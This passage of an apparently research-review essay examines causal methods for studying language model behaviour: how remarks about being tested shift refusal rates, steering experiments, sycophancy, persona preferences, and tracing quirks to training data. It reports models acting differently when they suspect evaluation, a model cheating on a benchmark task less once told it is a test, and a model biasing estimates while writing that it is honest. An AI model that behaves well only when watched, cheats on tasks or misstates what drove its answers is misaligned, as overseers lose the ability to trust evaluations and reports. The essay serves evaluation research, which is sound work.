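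Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about work at Apollo Research, reported effects in the same direction for a different behaviour. Removing awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

Zhuang and Aranguri's experiments suggest that compliance also depends on the kind of test awareness. In Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the 55 FORTRESS requests, they separated remarks about a test of ability ("the user might test if I follow instructions") from remarks about a test of safety. The model complied in 57.3% of the rollouts that mentioned a test of ability and 25.2% of those that mentioned a test of safety.

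To test whether the remark itself changed behaviour, the researchers took one rollout without such a remark for each of 52 requests, replaced a sentence of its reasoning with one of 11 remarks, and drew 50 continuations. They compared the results with those from a bare statement that the user was testing the model. Ten of the 11 remarks moved behaviour in the expected direction. Refusal rates differed by 21.9 points between a remark about following complex instructions and one about the model's ability to refuse. (The paper's results section states in places that the safety remarks increased compliance, but this is probably a slip, because its discussion and charts of refusal rates imply the reverse.) The same pattern appeared in a second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think.

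This is good evidence that what a model writes about a test's purpose affects whether it refuses. It doesn't show how much mentioning a test matters in itself, because the comparison text also mentioned one.

Zhuang and Aranguri tried before-and-after sampling, but when they cut the reasoning just before a remark, Qwen3-32B made the same kind of remark again in 66% of continuations, often in the very next sentence. By the formula above, only about a third of any effect would be visible. They conclude that the request and the earlier reasoning largely determine which kind of remark this model makes. For Kimi K2.5, however, Aranguri and Bloom had traced the change to the sentence itself.

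### How the results fit together

Knecht and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, as did Aranguri and Bloom, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The benchmarks are a more likely explanation. Knecht and colleagues used ordinary released models without trying to get round their safeguards, and harmful answers were rare. A model that already refuses 97% of requests can raise its refusal rate by at most 3 percentage points. Qwen3-32B refused only 44.7% of the time on Zhuang and Aranguri's selection of FORTRESS requests, so its rate had plenty of room to rise or fall. But they had chosen the 55 requests that prompted the most talk of testing, so their figures don't describe harmful requests in general.

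The wording of the inserted remarks may also help explain the small effects. Knecht and colleagues used a small number of sentences across all the benchmarks. A general remark about evaluation might lead the model to show off its abilities in one rollout and be careful in another, so the average effect could be close to zero. Such sentences are also more likely to be off-policy. But artificial wording can't fully explain the small effects, because they also appeared in the removal design, which starts from remarks that the models wrote themselves.

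The two sides nearly agree on Qwen3-32B. Knecht and colleagues found most of their safety effect in this model, and Zhuang and Aranguri found large shifts in it. The evidence is consistent with a remark affecting the outcome when a model is undecided about an adversarial request, but making little difference when the model would have refused anyway. For political answers, the remark seems to matter mainly at the start of the reasoning. Nobody has yet run all the designs on the same models with both kinds of prompt, which would be the obvious way to check this.

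### Awareness that stays unwritten

Deleting a remark about testing doesn't necessarily delete whatever led the model to make it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied this in models they had trained to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often when a task looked like a test. They resampled the reasoning until no detectable remark about testing remained. One model still used type hints 7.0 points more in test-like settings, and a smaller model used them 65.3 points more. The setting is a common cause of the remark and the type hints, so removing the remark can't remove the whole link.

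It is uncertain how often this happens in other models. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* describes similar type-hint models whose evaluation awareness nearly always appears in their written text, except when they are told to answer immediately without reasoning. Methods that rely on the written text would work much better on those models.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could tell test prompts from ordinary conversations by the internal activations of six open-weight models. But the strength of that signal hardly predicted which test prompts would lead a model to mention a test, and the rank correlation never exceeded 0.19. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored zero for such mentions, which weakens the evidence that the signal and the mentions are separate.

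Aranguri measured, at each sentence break, the probability that the model would write "The user might be testing" next. This probability can be high even in a rollout where the sentence never appears. It was nearly the same across rollouts from the same FORTRESS prompt, whether or not they mentioned a test. That difference between rollouts accounted for 0.4% of the variation in the probability, while whether the prompt ever produced such a remark accounted for 24.9%.

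If all rollouts of a prompt were about equally likely to include the remark that this may be a test, its appearance is close to a random draw, and comparing rollouts with and without it is nearly as good as an experiment. But the model may also suspect a test in rollouts without the remark. The comparison measures the effect of *writing* the suspicion, and any effect of suspecting silently is present in both groups and cancels out. A study can therefore find almost no effect of the remark in a model whose behaviour depends heavily on whether it is being tested.

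Some researchers study silent awareness by changing a model's internal activations, but such a change may act on refusal directly, as *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns. Others read the activations without changing them. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts received a score that, under the scoring rules, means internal awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave almost no indication of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A judge who sees a connection in one transcript cannot compare it with a transcript in which the awareness is absent.

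A model's written reasoning can also omit or deny what influenced its answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a good cause would receive money if the estimate was above a certain number or, in a matched version, below it. The true number is the same in both versions, so a consistent difference between the estimates has to come from the donation condition. Most models showed some difference. In one example, the good cause would receive money if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate under 40 million. Its estimates fell from 54 million to 36 million as it reasoned, even as it wrote that it was being honest. Qwen models often wrote openly that they were aiming to help the good cause.

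Changing the bet shows where the bias came from. Someone who only counted statements in the reasoning might instead conclude that Claude's promises of honesty lead to low estimates. Testing whether the promises themselves have any effect would still require one of the sentence-level designs.

### Telling the model in the prompt

A researcher who wants to measure the combined effect of a model's awareness that it is being tested, whether written or silent, can state in the prompt that the task is a test. The prompt comes before everything the model writes, so this statement can affect the model's behaviour both through remarks in its reasoning and without them.

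Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this at OpenAI with agents that come across warnings or restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for substantially improved its performance if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened it if the purpose was wrong. This fits Zhuang and Aranguri's result, in that what the model thinks the test is about matters more than whether it thinks it is being tested. All six models in the study also did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, so awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is.

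Other instructions in the prompt can also work in one agent but not another. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. The agents favoured some names over others. An instruction to grade fairly removed this bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

The effect of earlier text can differ even between successive versions of a model. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The results are tentative and come from a single, rather obvious trap, but Fable 5.2's 27-point drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that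 awareness of testing has little effect on current models. A before-and-after comparison on the same task could test whether Fable 5.2 would also cheat less after writing the same thought in its own reasoning.

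## A shared disposition, and text the model reads as evidence about itself

A reflective disposition could explain why a model both adds disclaimers and writes about minds, but only if it also predicts behaviours other than the ones that suggested it. Otherwise it just renames the pattern, and someone could invent such a disposition for any two behaviours. If the disposition does explain why the two go together, the topic and the disclaimer should be independent among rollouts in which it is equally strong, and changing it should change how often both appear.

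### One disposition or a network of habits

In the self-selection version of the invented example, 40% of rollouts are reflective. A reflective manner raises the share of texts on minds by 80 points (from 8% to 88%) and the share with disclaimers by 50 (from 16% to 66%). Write $p$ for the share of reflective rollouts and $\delta_i$ for the rise in behaviour $i$. If the behaviours are independent among reflective rollouts and among unreflective ones, then

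$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i,X_j)=p(1-p)\,\delta_i\,\delta_j.$$

For topic and disclaimer this gives $0.4\times0.6\times0.8\times0.5=0.096$, the covariance in the invented table. Suppose a reflective manner also makes a closing question to the reader 40 points more common. The covariance of the question with the topic then has to be 0.077, and with the disclaimer 0.048. With only two or three behaviours, we can usually choose the $\delta$s to fit whatever we observe. A fourth behaviour makes the claim testable, because the equation then implies

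$$\mathrm{Cov}_{12}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{34}=\mathrm{Cov}_{13}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{24}=\mathrm{Cov}_{14}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{23}.$$

In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman used relations of this kind to argue that one general ability lies behind people's marks in different subjects.

The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues have questioned whether such traits need to be causes. On their view, the symptoms of depression may go together because sleeplessness causes tiredness and tiredness causes poor concentration, without an underlying condition that causes them all. Similarly, a "reflective" model might just have habits that sustain each other. Writing about minds leads to a disclaimer, the disclaimer leads to a question for the reader, and the question leads back to minds. A dense network of such habits can produce much the same correlations as a single disposition, so researchers can't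 tell the two apart by how well the equations fit. Intervening on one behaviour is more informative. Deleting the disclaimers should lead to fewer questions later in the text if the habits sustain each other, but not if the questions come from a disposition that was there from the start.

### Stated preferences and later conduct

Researchers can measure a preference in one conversation and test what it predicts in another. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five frontier models choose between pairs drawn from 72 entities a user might donate to. In separate conversations, they asked the models for donation advice. The models' recommendations closely matched their preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused to give advice more often when the choice included entities they liked less (correlations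 of 0.57 to 0.83). The refusals are more informative than the recommendations, because asking for donation advice is close to asking the original question about preferences.

The model stated its preferences and gave its advice in separate conversations with no shared text, so stating a preference can't have influenced the advice. The remaining explanations are a lasting preference or a common cause in training, such as documents that praise some entities and criticise others. Slama and colleagues call their evidence correlational and think the correlation probably reflects associations from the training data.

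The preferences were much less useful for predicting how well the models performed. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Accuracy rose with preference in two models, but in the one with the stronger correlation it rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. One model showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear relation. On longer tasks with tools, no model did significantly better for the entities it preferred, though the researchers used only ten entities there and could have missed small effects. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also describes a gap between preferences and behaviour. Its fitted preferences predicted 94.4% of held-out choices across seven models, but these were more choices of the same kind, so the result is evidence of consistency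 rather than of a wider disposition.

### Steering

Steering tests whether changing a disposition changes both behaviours. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. Researchers collect activations from texts with a behaviour and texts without it, average each set, and subtract one average from the other. The result, $w$, is a direction in the space of activations. While the model writes, they add a multiple of it to the activation $h$ at a chosen layer:

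$$h'=h+\alpha w.$$

A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this method for character traits in their 2025 work on "persona vectors".

If steering raises the share of reflective rollouts in the invented example from 40% to 60%, texts on minds should rise by 16 points and disclaimers by 10. But if writing about minds causes disclaimers, steering that only makes the model choose that topic more often will also raise disclaimers, by about 6 points when texts on minds rise by 16. The researcher therefore has to steer again with the topic fixed. Steering a reflective disposition would still add 10 points to the disclaimer rate, while steering only a preference for the topic would add nothing.

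If one set of examples contains texts with both behaviours and the other contains texts with neither, $w$ may combine two unrelated directions, one for each behaviour, and adding it will change both. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* by varying agreement and praise independently in their examples. They point out that a direction from mixed examples still overlaps with each behaviour. This may be why Chen and colleagues, among others, could steer "sycophancy" as if it were one trait.

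Any sufficiently large change to the activations may alter what a model writes, so researchers also steer with random directions of the same size for comparison. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports an average deception score of 49.7 without steering in a test of misleading omissions. At the strongest setting, six random directions gave scores between 40.2 and 63.8, so a ten-point change would mean little. Subtracting a direction taken from prompts with instructed deception lowered the score to 14.2, which is hard to attribute to chance.

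Fluency also needs checking. In the same experiments, subtracting one of the deception directions *raised* the fabrication score from 6.2 to 35.8, while the coherence rating fell from 100 to 80. The judge may be scoring a damaged model's confusion as fabrication. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes steering in general as "controlled damage", even though it reports better results from the method than earlier work did.

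Steering a model can produce fluent text and still be too artificial to show how the model normally works. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined an internal feature of the small model Gemma 2 2B that responds to names the model doesn't know. Strong steering with this feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature near the top of its natural range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error.

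They therefore recommend copying values between natural inputs. "Installation" copies the value from an input where the model shows the behaviour into a matched input where it doesn't, and "removal" does the reverse. For the unknown-name feature, installation reproduced 12% of the natural difference in behaviour and removal eliminated 7%. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing a broader direction for unknown names reproduced 89%, but removing it still eliminated only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. A direction can therefore be almost enough to produce a behaviour even though the model barely depends on it.

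### Similar behaviours that come apart

Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer agreement with a user's mistakes and flattery of the user largely separately, although both look like signs of the same eagerness to please. They also steered agreement with true claims. In Qwen3-30B, steering agreement with false claims changed its rate by an average of 16.6 points across the layers, while the largest change in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Steering praise changed its rate by 9.3 points and the others by no more than 0.4. The separation was less clean in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9.

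Most of these tests used simple arithmetic and facts, and the researchers themselves added the praise to the example answers. But agreement with false claims could still be steered separately on harder questions, where it changed 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behaviour. This is good evidence that no single mechanism produces everything people call sycophancy.

Whether two behaviours share a mechanism can also depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving in on a factual error with adopting a user's opinion. It uses double dissociation, a test from cognitive science of whether each of two abilities can be damaged without affecting the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the steering directions for the two behaviours were close to parallel, with a cosine of 0.84, and each direction worked about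 as well on the other behaviour as on its own. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine was −0.11. Steering with the opinion direction moved that model's rate of opinion sycophancy over a range of 59 points, compared with 19 for the factual direction. Finding a reflective disposition in one model therefore wouldn't establish that other models have it.

### Deception features and claims of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered a behaviour close to the invented disclaimer. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing and then asked whether it was conscious, while adjusting features labelled as related to deception and roleplay. The model said it was conscious in 96% of runs when they suppressed several of these features and in 16% when they amplified them.

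The model also answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more accurately when the features were suppressed (a score of 0.44) than when they were amplified (0.20). Berg and colleagues conclude that the features may affect honesty in general, and that the model may be roleplaying when it *denies* having experiences. On this reading, one disposition produces both false answers and denials of consciousness.

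In tests of alternative explanations, steering produced no claims of experience when the prompts left out the self-focusing exercise, and it made little systematic difference to how the model responded to requests for violent, sexual or other disallowed content. But the main experiment only compares suppression with amplification, without steering unrelated features at equal strength as a control. The TruthfulQA scores also don't show whether suppression made the model more accurate or amplification made it less accurate.

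Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, studied the question without steering. They trained classifiers on activations to detect whether a model represents an answer as true, using questions with known answers and sometimes telling the model to answer wrongly. They then asked models roughly 50 questions about consciousness. Llama 3.1 70B gave an average probability of 23% to saying that it was conscious or had experiences, and the classifier's average was 21%, so the classifier gave no sign that the denials were lies. This conclusion relies mainly on the most stable type of classifier, because the results of two other types changed a good deal when the researchers told the model which answer to give.

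The two studies may not contradict each other. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that the "deception" features might track compliance with post-training, in which case suppressing them would put the model into a different state rather than stop it lying. Kaiser and Enderby also didn't use the self-focusing prompt, which may be necessary for the effect. Running their classifiers during Berg and colleagues' experiment would help settle the matter. For now, it seems safer to say that the features affect both accuracy and claims of experience than to call them an honesty disposition, since that name relies on a disputed label.

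### Preferences that follow the persona

A model can also play different characters, or personas, with different preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann et al., 2026) looked for a direction that represents how much a model favours a task, using choices Gemma 3 27B made in its ordinary role as an assistant. The direction's scores correlated at 0.87 with the model's preferences over new tasks, and at 0.83 for tasks from a topic left out of the data used to derive it. Adding the direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

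Harmful tasks scored 4.52 points below harmless ones on this direction when the model acted as an assistant, but 1.15 points above them when it was prompted to play an evil character. A separate model that only encodes what a text is about didn't show this reversal, so the content of the tasks probably doesn't explain it. The direction derived from the assistant's choices also steered the choices of every other persona tested.

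So all the personas seem to share part of the mechanism, but what it favours depends on which persona is active. On open-ended prompts, steering along the direction made the evil character more evil but did not make the assistant measurably more so. A disposition that predicts both topic and disclaimer in one persona may predict neither in another. If a prompt can change the persona, a sentence in the model's own answer might too.

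### Text as evidence about its author

The possibility of a shared disposition creates the hardest problem for experiments that plant text. In a language model's training data, what people have written is evidence of what they are like, and so of what they will write next. A model that predicts well will use that evidence when it continues a text. It receives the same tokens whether it sampled a sentence itself or a researcher planted it, so a planted disclaimer can make it continue as the kind of author who writes disclaimers, even if the disclaimer gives no other reason to write about minds.

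Write $r$ for the kind of author, $t$ for the topic word and $D$ for a later disclaimer. In the self-selection example, disclaimers depend only on the kind of author, so a good predictor will compute

$$P(D\mid t)=\sum_r P(D\mid r)\,P(r\mid t),\qquad P(r\mid t)\propto P(t\mid r)\,P(r).$$

Suppose that the authors in the training data follow the same percentages as the rollouts in that example. The model then assigns an 88% probability to a reflective author after reading the topic "Minds", and 8% after any other topic. It will therefore add disclaimers to 60% of its texts on minds and 20% of the rest, even when a researcher picked the topic by tossing a coin.

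A predictor that took the coin toss into account would leave out the factor $P(t\mid r)$, because the toss isn't evidence about the author. It would then add disclaimers to 36% of texts on either topic. Ortega and colleagues derive this correction from their game with the prize and the frog, and call the uncorrected inference a self-delusion. They also show that training can teach a model to avoid this mistake by treating marked actions as interventions.

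The experiment with the planted topic still shows influence, meaning that forcing the first behaviour shifts the second. The word "Minds" does make this model write more disclaimers. But the experiment doesn't show whether this happens because the subject of minds calls for disclaimers or because the word changes the kind of author the model is predicting.

One way to separate the two explanations is to describe the author in the prompt. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion disappears when the predictor can already see the hidden fact, because its own action then gives it no further information about that fact. Similarly, if the prompt establishes that the writer is reflective, a planted topic word adds little information about the writer. In the invented example, disclaimers should then appear in 66% of texts whatever the topic. But if the topic itself makes disclaimers more appropriate,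 their frequency should still differ between topics.

### Looking for a change of author

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models revise the author in this way. It studies language models that play human participants in experiments. Suppose a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two fitness coaches. If one coach uses technical language, the model may start to play a serious athlete, while with the other coach it may play someone who seldom exercises. The experiment would then compare the reactions of two different men, even though the prompts describe the same man.

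To detect such a shift, the researchers ask about things that the treatment couldn't change in a real person, such as race or citizenship. Epidemiologists call these negative control outcomes. If $Z$ is the answer and $A$ the treatment, the total variation distance measures how far the two sets of answers differ:

$$\mathrm{TVD}=\tfrac12\sum_z\big|P(Z=z\mid A=1)-P(Z=z\mid A=0)\big|.$$

If the simulated person is a citizen in 90% of runs under one treatment and 70% under the other, the distance is 0.2. Small samples give a distance above zero even when nothing has changed, so the useful baseline is the distance between two batches of runs under the same treatment.

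In one experiment, researchers gave each simulated person an age and a sex, then put a leading statement before a survey question. The models' answers about the simulated person's citizenship, race and politics varied with the statement. A persuasive statement could also change some of a real person's political answers, but not their race or citizenship, so those two are better controls.

Adding general details such as region and income to the description sometimes increased the difference. Adding answers to questions closely related to the experiment usually reduced it, although GPT-OSS-20B changed little in several tests. The apparent effect of the treatment also shifted as the descriptions became fuller, then levelled off. This suggests that some of the original effect came from a change in the person the model was playing. Lin and colleagues studied simulated people, whose descriptions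 leave most facts open. A chatbot's usual character may be more stable.

The same check would work for planted topics. Suppose a researcher overwrites the topic line and finds that essays on gardens use British spelling more often than essays on minds. Writing about gardens doesn't require British spelling, so a more likely explanation is that gardening essays in the training data come disproportionately from British writers, and that the topic word has changed the kind of writer the model is imitating.

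### The same words with a different person responsible

A more direct design keeps the words the same and varies who is responsible for them. For example, a disclaimer is evidence about the writer if the writer chose to include it, but hardly any if the website requires one on every page or the user supplied it as the essay's opening quotation.

In this version of the invented example, the disclaimer comes first and the topic depends only on the kind of author. The researcher makes the first line either the disclaimer or a neutral sentence. In some prompts the writer is free to choose either opening, while in others the website requires the one that appears. If the model treats the disclaimer as evidence about the author, the share of texts on minds should be 67% after a disclaimer that looks freely chosen, compared with 25% after a neutral sentence that does. When the website requires the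 sentence, the share should be 40% with either one. If the disclaimer's content leads the model to write about minds, the 42-point difference should appear whether or not the sentence is required.

The prompts have to differ because they explain who is responsible, and that explanation might itself affect the topic. The neutral sentence controls for this because it appears with the same explanations. All the prompts should also contain the wording of both sentences, so that no model reads about AI in only one condition.

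*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* describes an experiment with a similar structure, in which models stuck to an earlier answer only if it appeared to be their own. They changed their answer 17.2% of the time when their own earlier answer was shown, about half as often as when it was hidden.

Lehr and colleagues' study of GPT-4o's essays on Vladimir Putin also varied responsibility by having the model write either under orders or with a nominal choice. The rating shifted more with a choice, for both favourable and hostile essays. Compared with control essays about the normal distribution, favourable essays raised the standardised rating by 0.95 under orders and 1.24 with a choice, while hostile essays lowered it by 0.81 and 1.09. The effect of choice on hostile essays looks smaller in the raw ratings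 only because ratings in the choice condition were slightly higher overall.

This fits the idea that a chosen essay is better evidence of its author's opinions than an ordered one. But even the ordered essays produced about three quarters of the full shift, so much of the effect must come from something other than nominal choice, such as a tendency to continue in the same tone, which Lehr and colleagues call a context window effect. Because the researchers weighted the choice so heavily towards one side, even a "chosen" essay is weak evidence about its author. A more balanced choice might produce a bigger difference between chosen and ordered essays.

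The main weakness is that GPT-4o wrote new essays in each condition, so the text differed along with the instruction. Adjusting for Claude 3.5's ratings of the essays may have missed differences that affect GPT-4o. A simple improvement would be to insert the same saved essays after both kinds of instruction. Any remaining difference in GPT-4o's ratings would then come from the instruction.

Psychologists have several explanations for the similar effect in people. Leon Festinger attributed it to discomfort when people's actions and opinions conflict. Daryl Bem argued that people infer their own opinions from what they do, much as an outsider would, which is close to the account of a text predictor above. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) built these theories and Elliot Aronson's theory of self-consistency into simulated people run by a language model. A minimal version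 without any of the theories showed no attitude change in any condition. GPT-4o, by contrast, changed its ratings without such help, though the simulation of human participants wasn't a replication of the essay study.

### Whether influence and disposition are still different

If a planted sentence can change the disposition, the two explanations are in one sense the same. On a fixed prompt, a disposition that varies between rollouts can only come from the earlier text in each rollout, so it isn't a separate cause from that text. If a disclaimer changes the inferred author and this leads to an essay on minds, the disclaimer has influenced the essay by changing the disposition.

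Self-selection and influence still differ in the order of events. In self-selection, the disposition comes before the disclaimer and would lead to essays on minds even without it. Cutting the text just before the disclaimer and preventing it from appearing would then leave essays on minds about as common as before. If the disclaimer itself creates the disposition, preventing it should make them less common. Both can happen in one rollout, when a slightly reflective opening leads to a disclaimer that makes the rest even more reflective. The experiment would then show a partial effect.

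How disclaimers lead to essays on minds also matters in practice. Suppose a company adds a compulsory disclaimer to everything its chatbot writes. If the content of disclaimers prompts the model to write such essays, the company should expect more of them. If disclaimers have this effect only as evidence about a writer who chose to include them, a plainly compulsory disclaimer should make no difference. It might still make a difference if the company inserts it into the chatbot's answers without telling the model where it came from.

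## Tracing both behaviours to the training data

A company knows where disclaimers come from if it adds them itself, but those the model writes unprompted come from something in its training, which may also explain their link with essays on minds. A common cause in training works differently within a single model than between models.

Within one model, a batch of training data can tie both behaviours to the same cue, such as the words "an AI" in some of the invented requests. Differences in training can also link the behaviours across models. A model trained on many example answers in which an assistant talks cautiously about its own nature may write more about minds and add more disclaimers than other models do.

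*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports a pattern of this second kind in 115 models. Models that tended to deny being conscious also tended to write about related themes, such as erasure and liminal spaces, while avoiding the vocabulary of consciousness. The paper concludes that training suppresses the words but not the interest in the subject. But the same correlation could arise if developers used similar training data, and comparing finished models can't show which explanation is right.

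A cue is easy to mistake for a disposition because it can appear in the model's own answer rather than in the prompt. If the training essays open reflectively, discuss minds and end with a disclaimer, a reflective first sentence in the model's answer can cue both the discussion of minds and the disclaimer, even if the prompt never changes. The outputs would look the same if that sentence had instead put the model into a reflective state.

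### Searching the data

The cheapest test is to look for the pairing in the training data. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, point out that such counts give only a correlation. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together, or for some other reason. The classic test would be to retrain the model on altered data, which they considered highly impractical for large models. Instead they adjusted for confounders $Z$ with Pearl's formula,

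$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z),$$

where $x$ is a statistic of the data and $y$ is the model's prediction. The formula gives the right answer only if $Z$ covers every confounder, which is hard to guarantee for a collection of text that nobody has read.

A search also needs some idea of what to look for. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced that need by labelling each text automatically with thousands of concepts. They then looked for pairs of concepts that have little to do with each other but often occur together. Their measure is

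$$\mathrm{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\log p(x,y)},$$

which is 0 for unrelated concepts and 1 for concepts that only ever occur together. Training data with the proportions of the invented table would score 0.36. In one of their tests the cut-off was 0.6, so a search for striking pairs could miss a link of that size.

They applied the method to 10,000 examples from the post-training data of Tülu 3, an open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. The word "hope" was more common in answers to prompts that contained mathematics, lists or mathematical formatting, because many of the solutions included the sentence "I hope it is correct". A model that generated some of the data had received a formatting instruction to write that sentence.

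Tülu 3 had learned to write the sentence in answers to mathematics problems, and also in answers to coding prompts that had several parts and featured a character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but different post-training, never wrote it. The source of a behaviour can therefore be in data on a different subject, and someone who searched only the coding examples would have missed the source of this one.

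### From a misplaced answer back to its source

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied such accidents more broadly in *Chunky Post-Training*. Developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. Each dataset also has accidental regularities, such as a typical way of phrasing questions, and the model may learn to use these as cues.

A user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. A parent told Claude Opus 4.5 that they had accidentally locked their son in his room and that his friend was crying. The model called this an amusing riddle and explained that the boy was a donkey. Contradicting a user and solving a riddle are both useful in some contexts, but something in each prompt triggered the behaviour where it was inappropriate.

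Murray and colleagues find these failures with a tool called SURF. It starts from a list of prompt features, such as "mentions cars" or "is in Russian", and a description of the failure. A language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, the model under test answers them, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100. In the next round, SURF is more likely to pick features from the highest-scoring prompts. After up to about 20 rounds, 52% of the prompts that SURF had kept for Haiku 4.5 produced an unwarranted contradiction, compared with 9% for Opus 4.5 and 85% for Tülu 3. Because SURF deliberately searches for prompts that cause failures, users will see such failures far less often.

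The habit depends on the exact wording. Haiku 4.5 rejected the sum in all 20 runs of "Does 2+5=7?" but in no runs of "Would 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's training data, so outsiders can't trace the habit any further.

A second tool, called TURF, can trace both behaviours of Tülu 3 to its training data. A language model first describes each of about 940,000 training examples by ten features of the prompt and ten of the answer. When Tülu 3 gives a misplaced answer, one judge lists the answer's features without knowing what was wrong with it, and another picks the features most responsible for the failure. TURF then finds the 1,000 answer features in the training data that are most similar to those, and counts how often each prompt feature occurs with them. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failing prompt with the highest count.

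Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal language. For that failure, "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" scored 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

The count measures only the share of examples with the behaviour that also contain the cue. If nearly all training examples with disclaimers were in English, "the prompt is in English" would score highly as a trigger for disclaimers, even if most English examples had none. A researcher should therefore also calculate the share of examples with the cue that show the behaviour.

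Adding the suspected cue to new prompts is a better test than counting. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the data-extraction exercises in Tülu 3's training data, with phrases such as "You will be shown". Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while Qwen2-7B, a model with different training, hardly changed. The cue probably lowered accuracy by shortening the answers, since Tülu 3 often gave a single word without any working, and skipping the working leads to mistakes. If so, the link between short answers and wrong ones comes from the training data and is also a case of one behaviour influencing the other.

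### Comparing stages of training

When developers release checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training, a researcher can give each one the same prompts to see when each behaviour first appears. Suppose the pretrained model already writes about minds 40% of the time, and disclaimers appear only once it has learned to imitate example answers. Then no single batch of data created both behaviours, though the later batch may still have made them occur together. If both appear at the same stage, a common training cause becomes more plausible. But a stage changes many behaviours at once, and one of these two may have caused the other.

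Behaviours that look related can also change by different amounts across training stages. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured two ways in which Olmo 3 might detect an unreliable source. The score for noticing an incoherent description of methods rose from 0.44 after the imitation stage to 0.61 after the last round of reinforcement learning. Over the same period, the score for noticing invented statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. This difference is evidence against the idea that both behaviours come from a general disposition to check sources.

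Three groups have tracked how often Olmo 3 makes remarks about being tested at different stages of its training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* sampled eight responses to each of 444 harmful requests. Such remarks appeared in about 1% of the model's reasoning at the end of pretraining. They became much more common in the imitation stage, dropped sharply after preference learning (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and rose again by about half during reinforcement learning.

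Heidari and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. The table gives the share of outputs in which their judge found at least a weak sign that the model thought it was being tested.

| Olmo 3 model | Pretrained | After imitation | After preference learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

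The larger model shows no drop after preference learning. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* also found similar rates before and after that stage, on two other sets of harmful requests, and a much higher rate after reinforcement learning. The rise during reinforcement learning in the larger model therefore seems reliable, but the drop may depend on the prompts or on what the judge counts as a remark.

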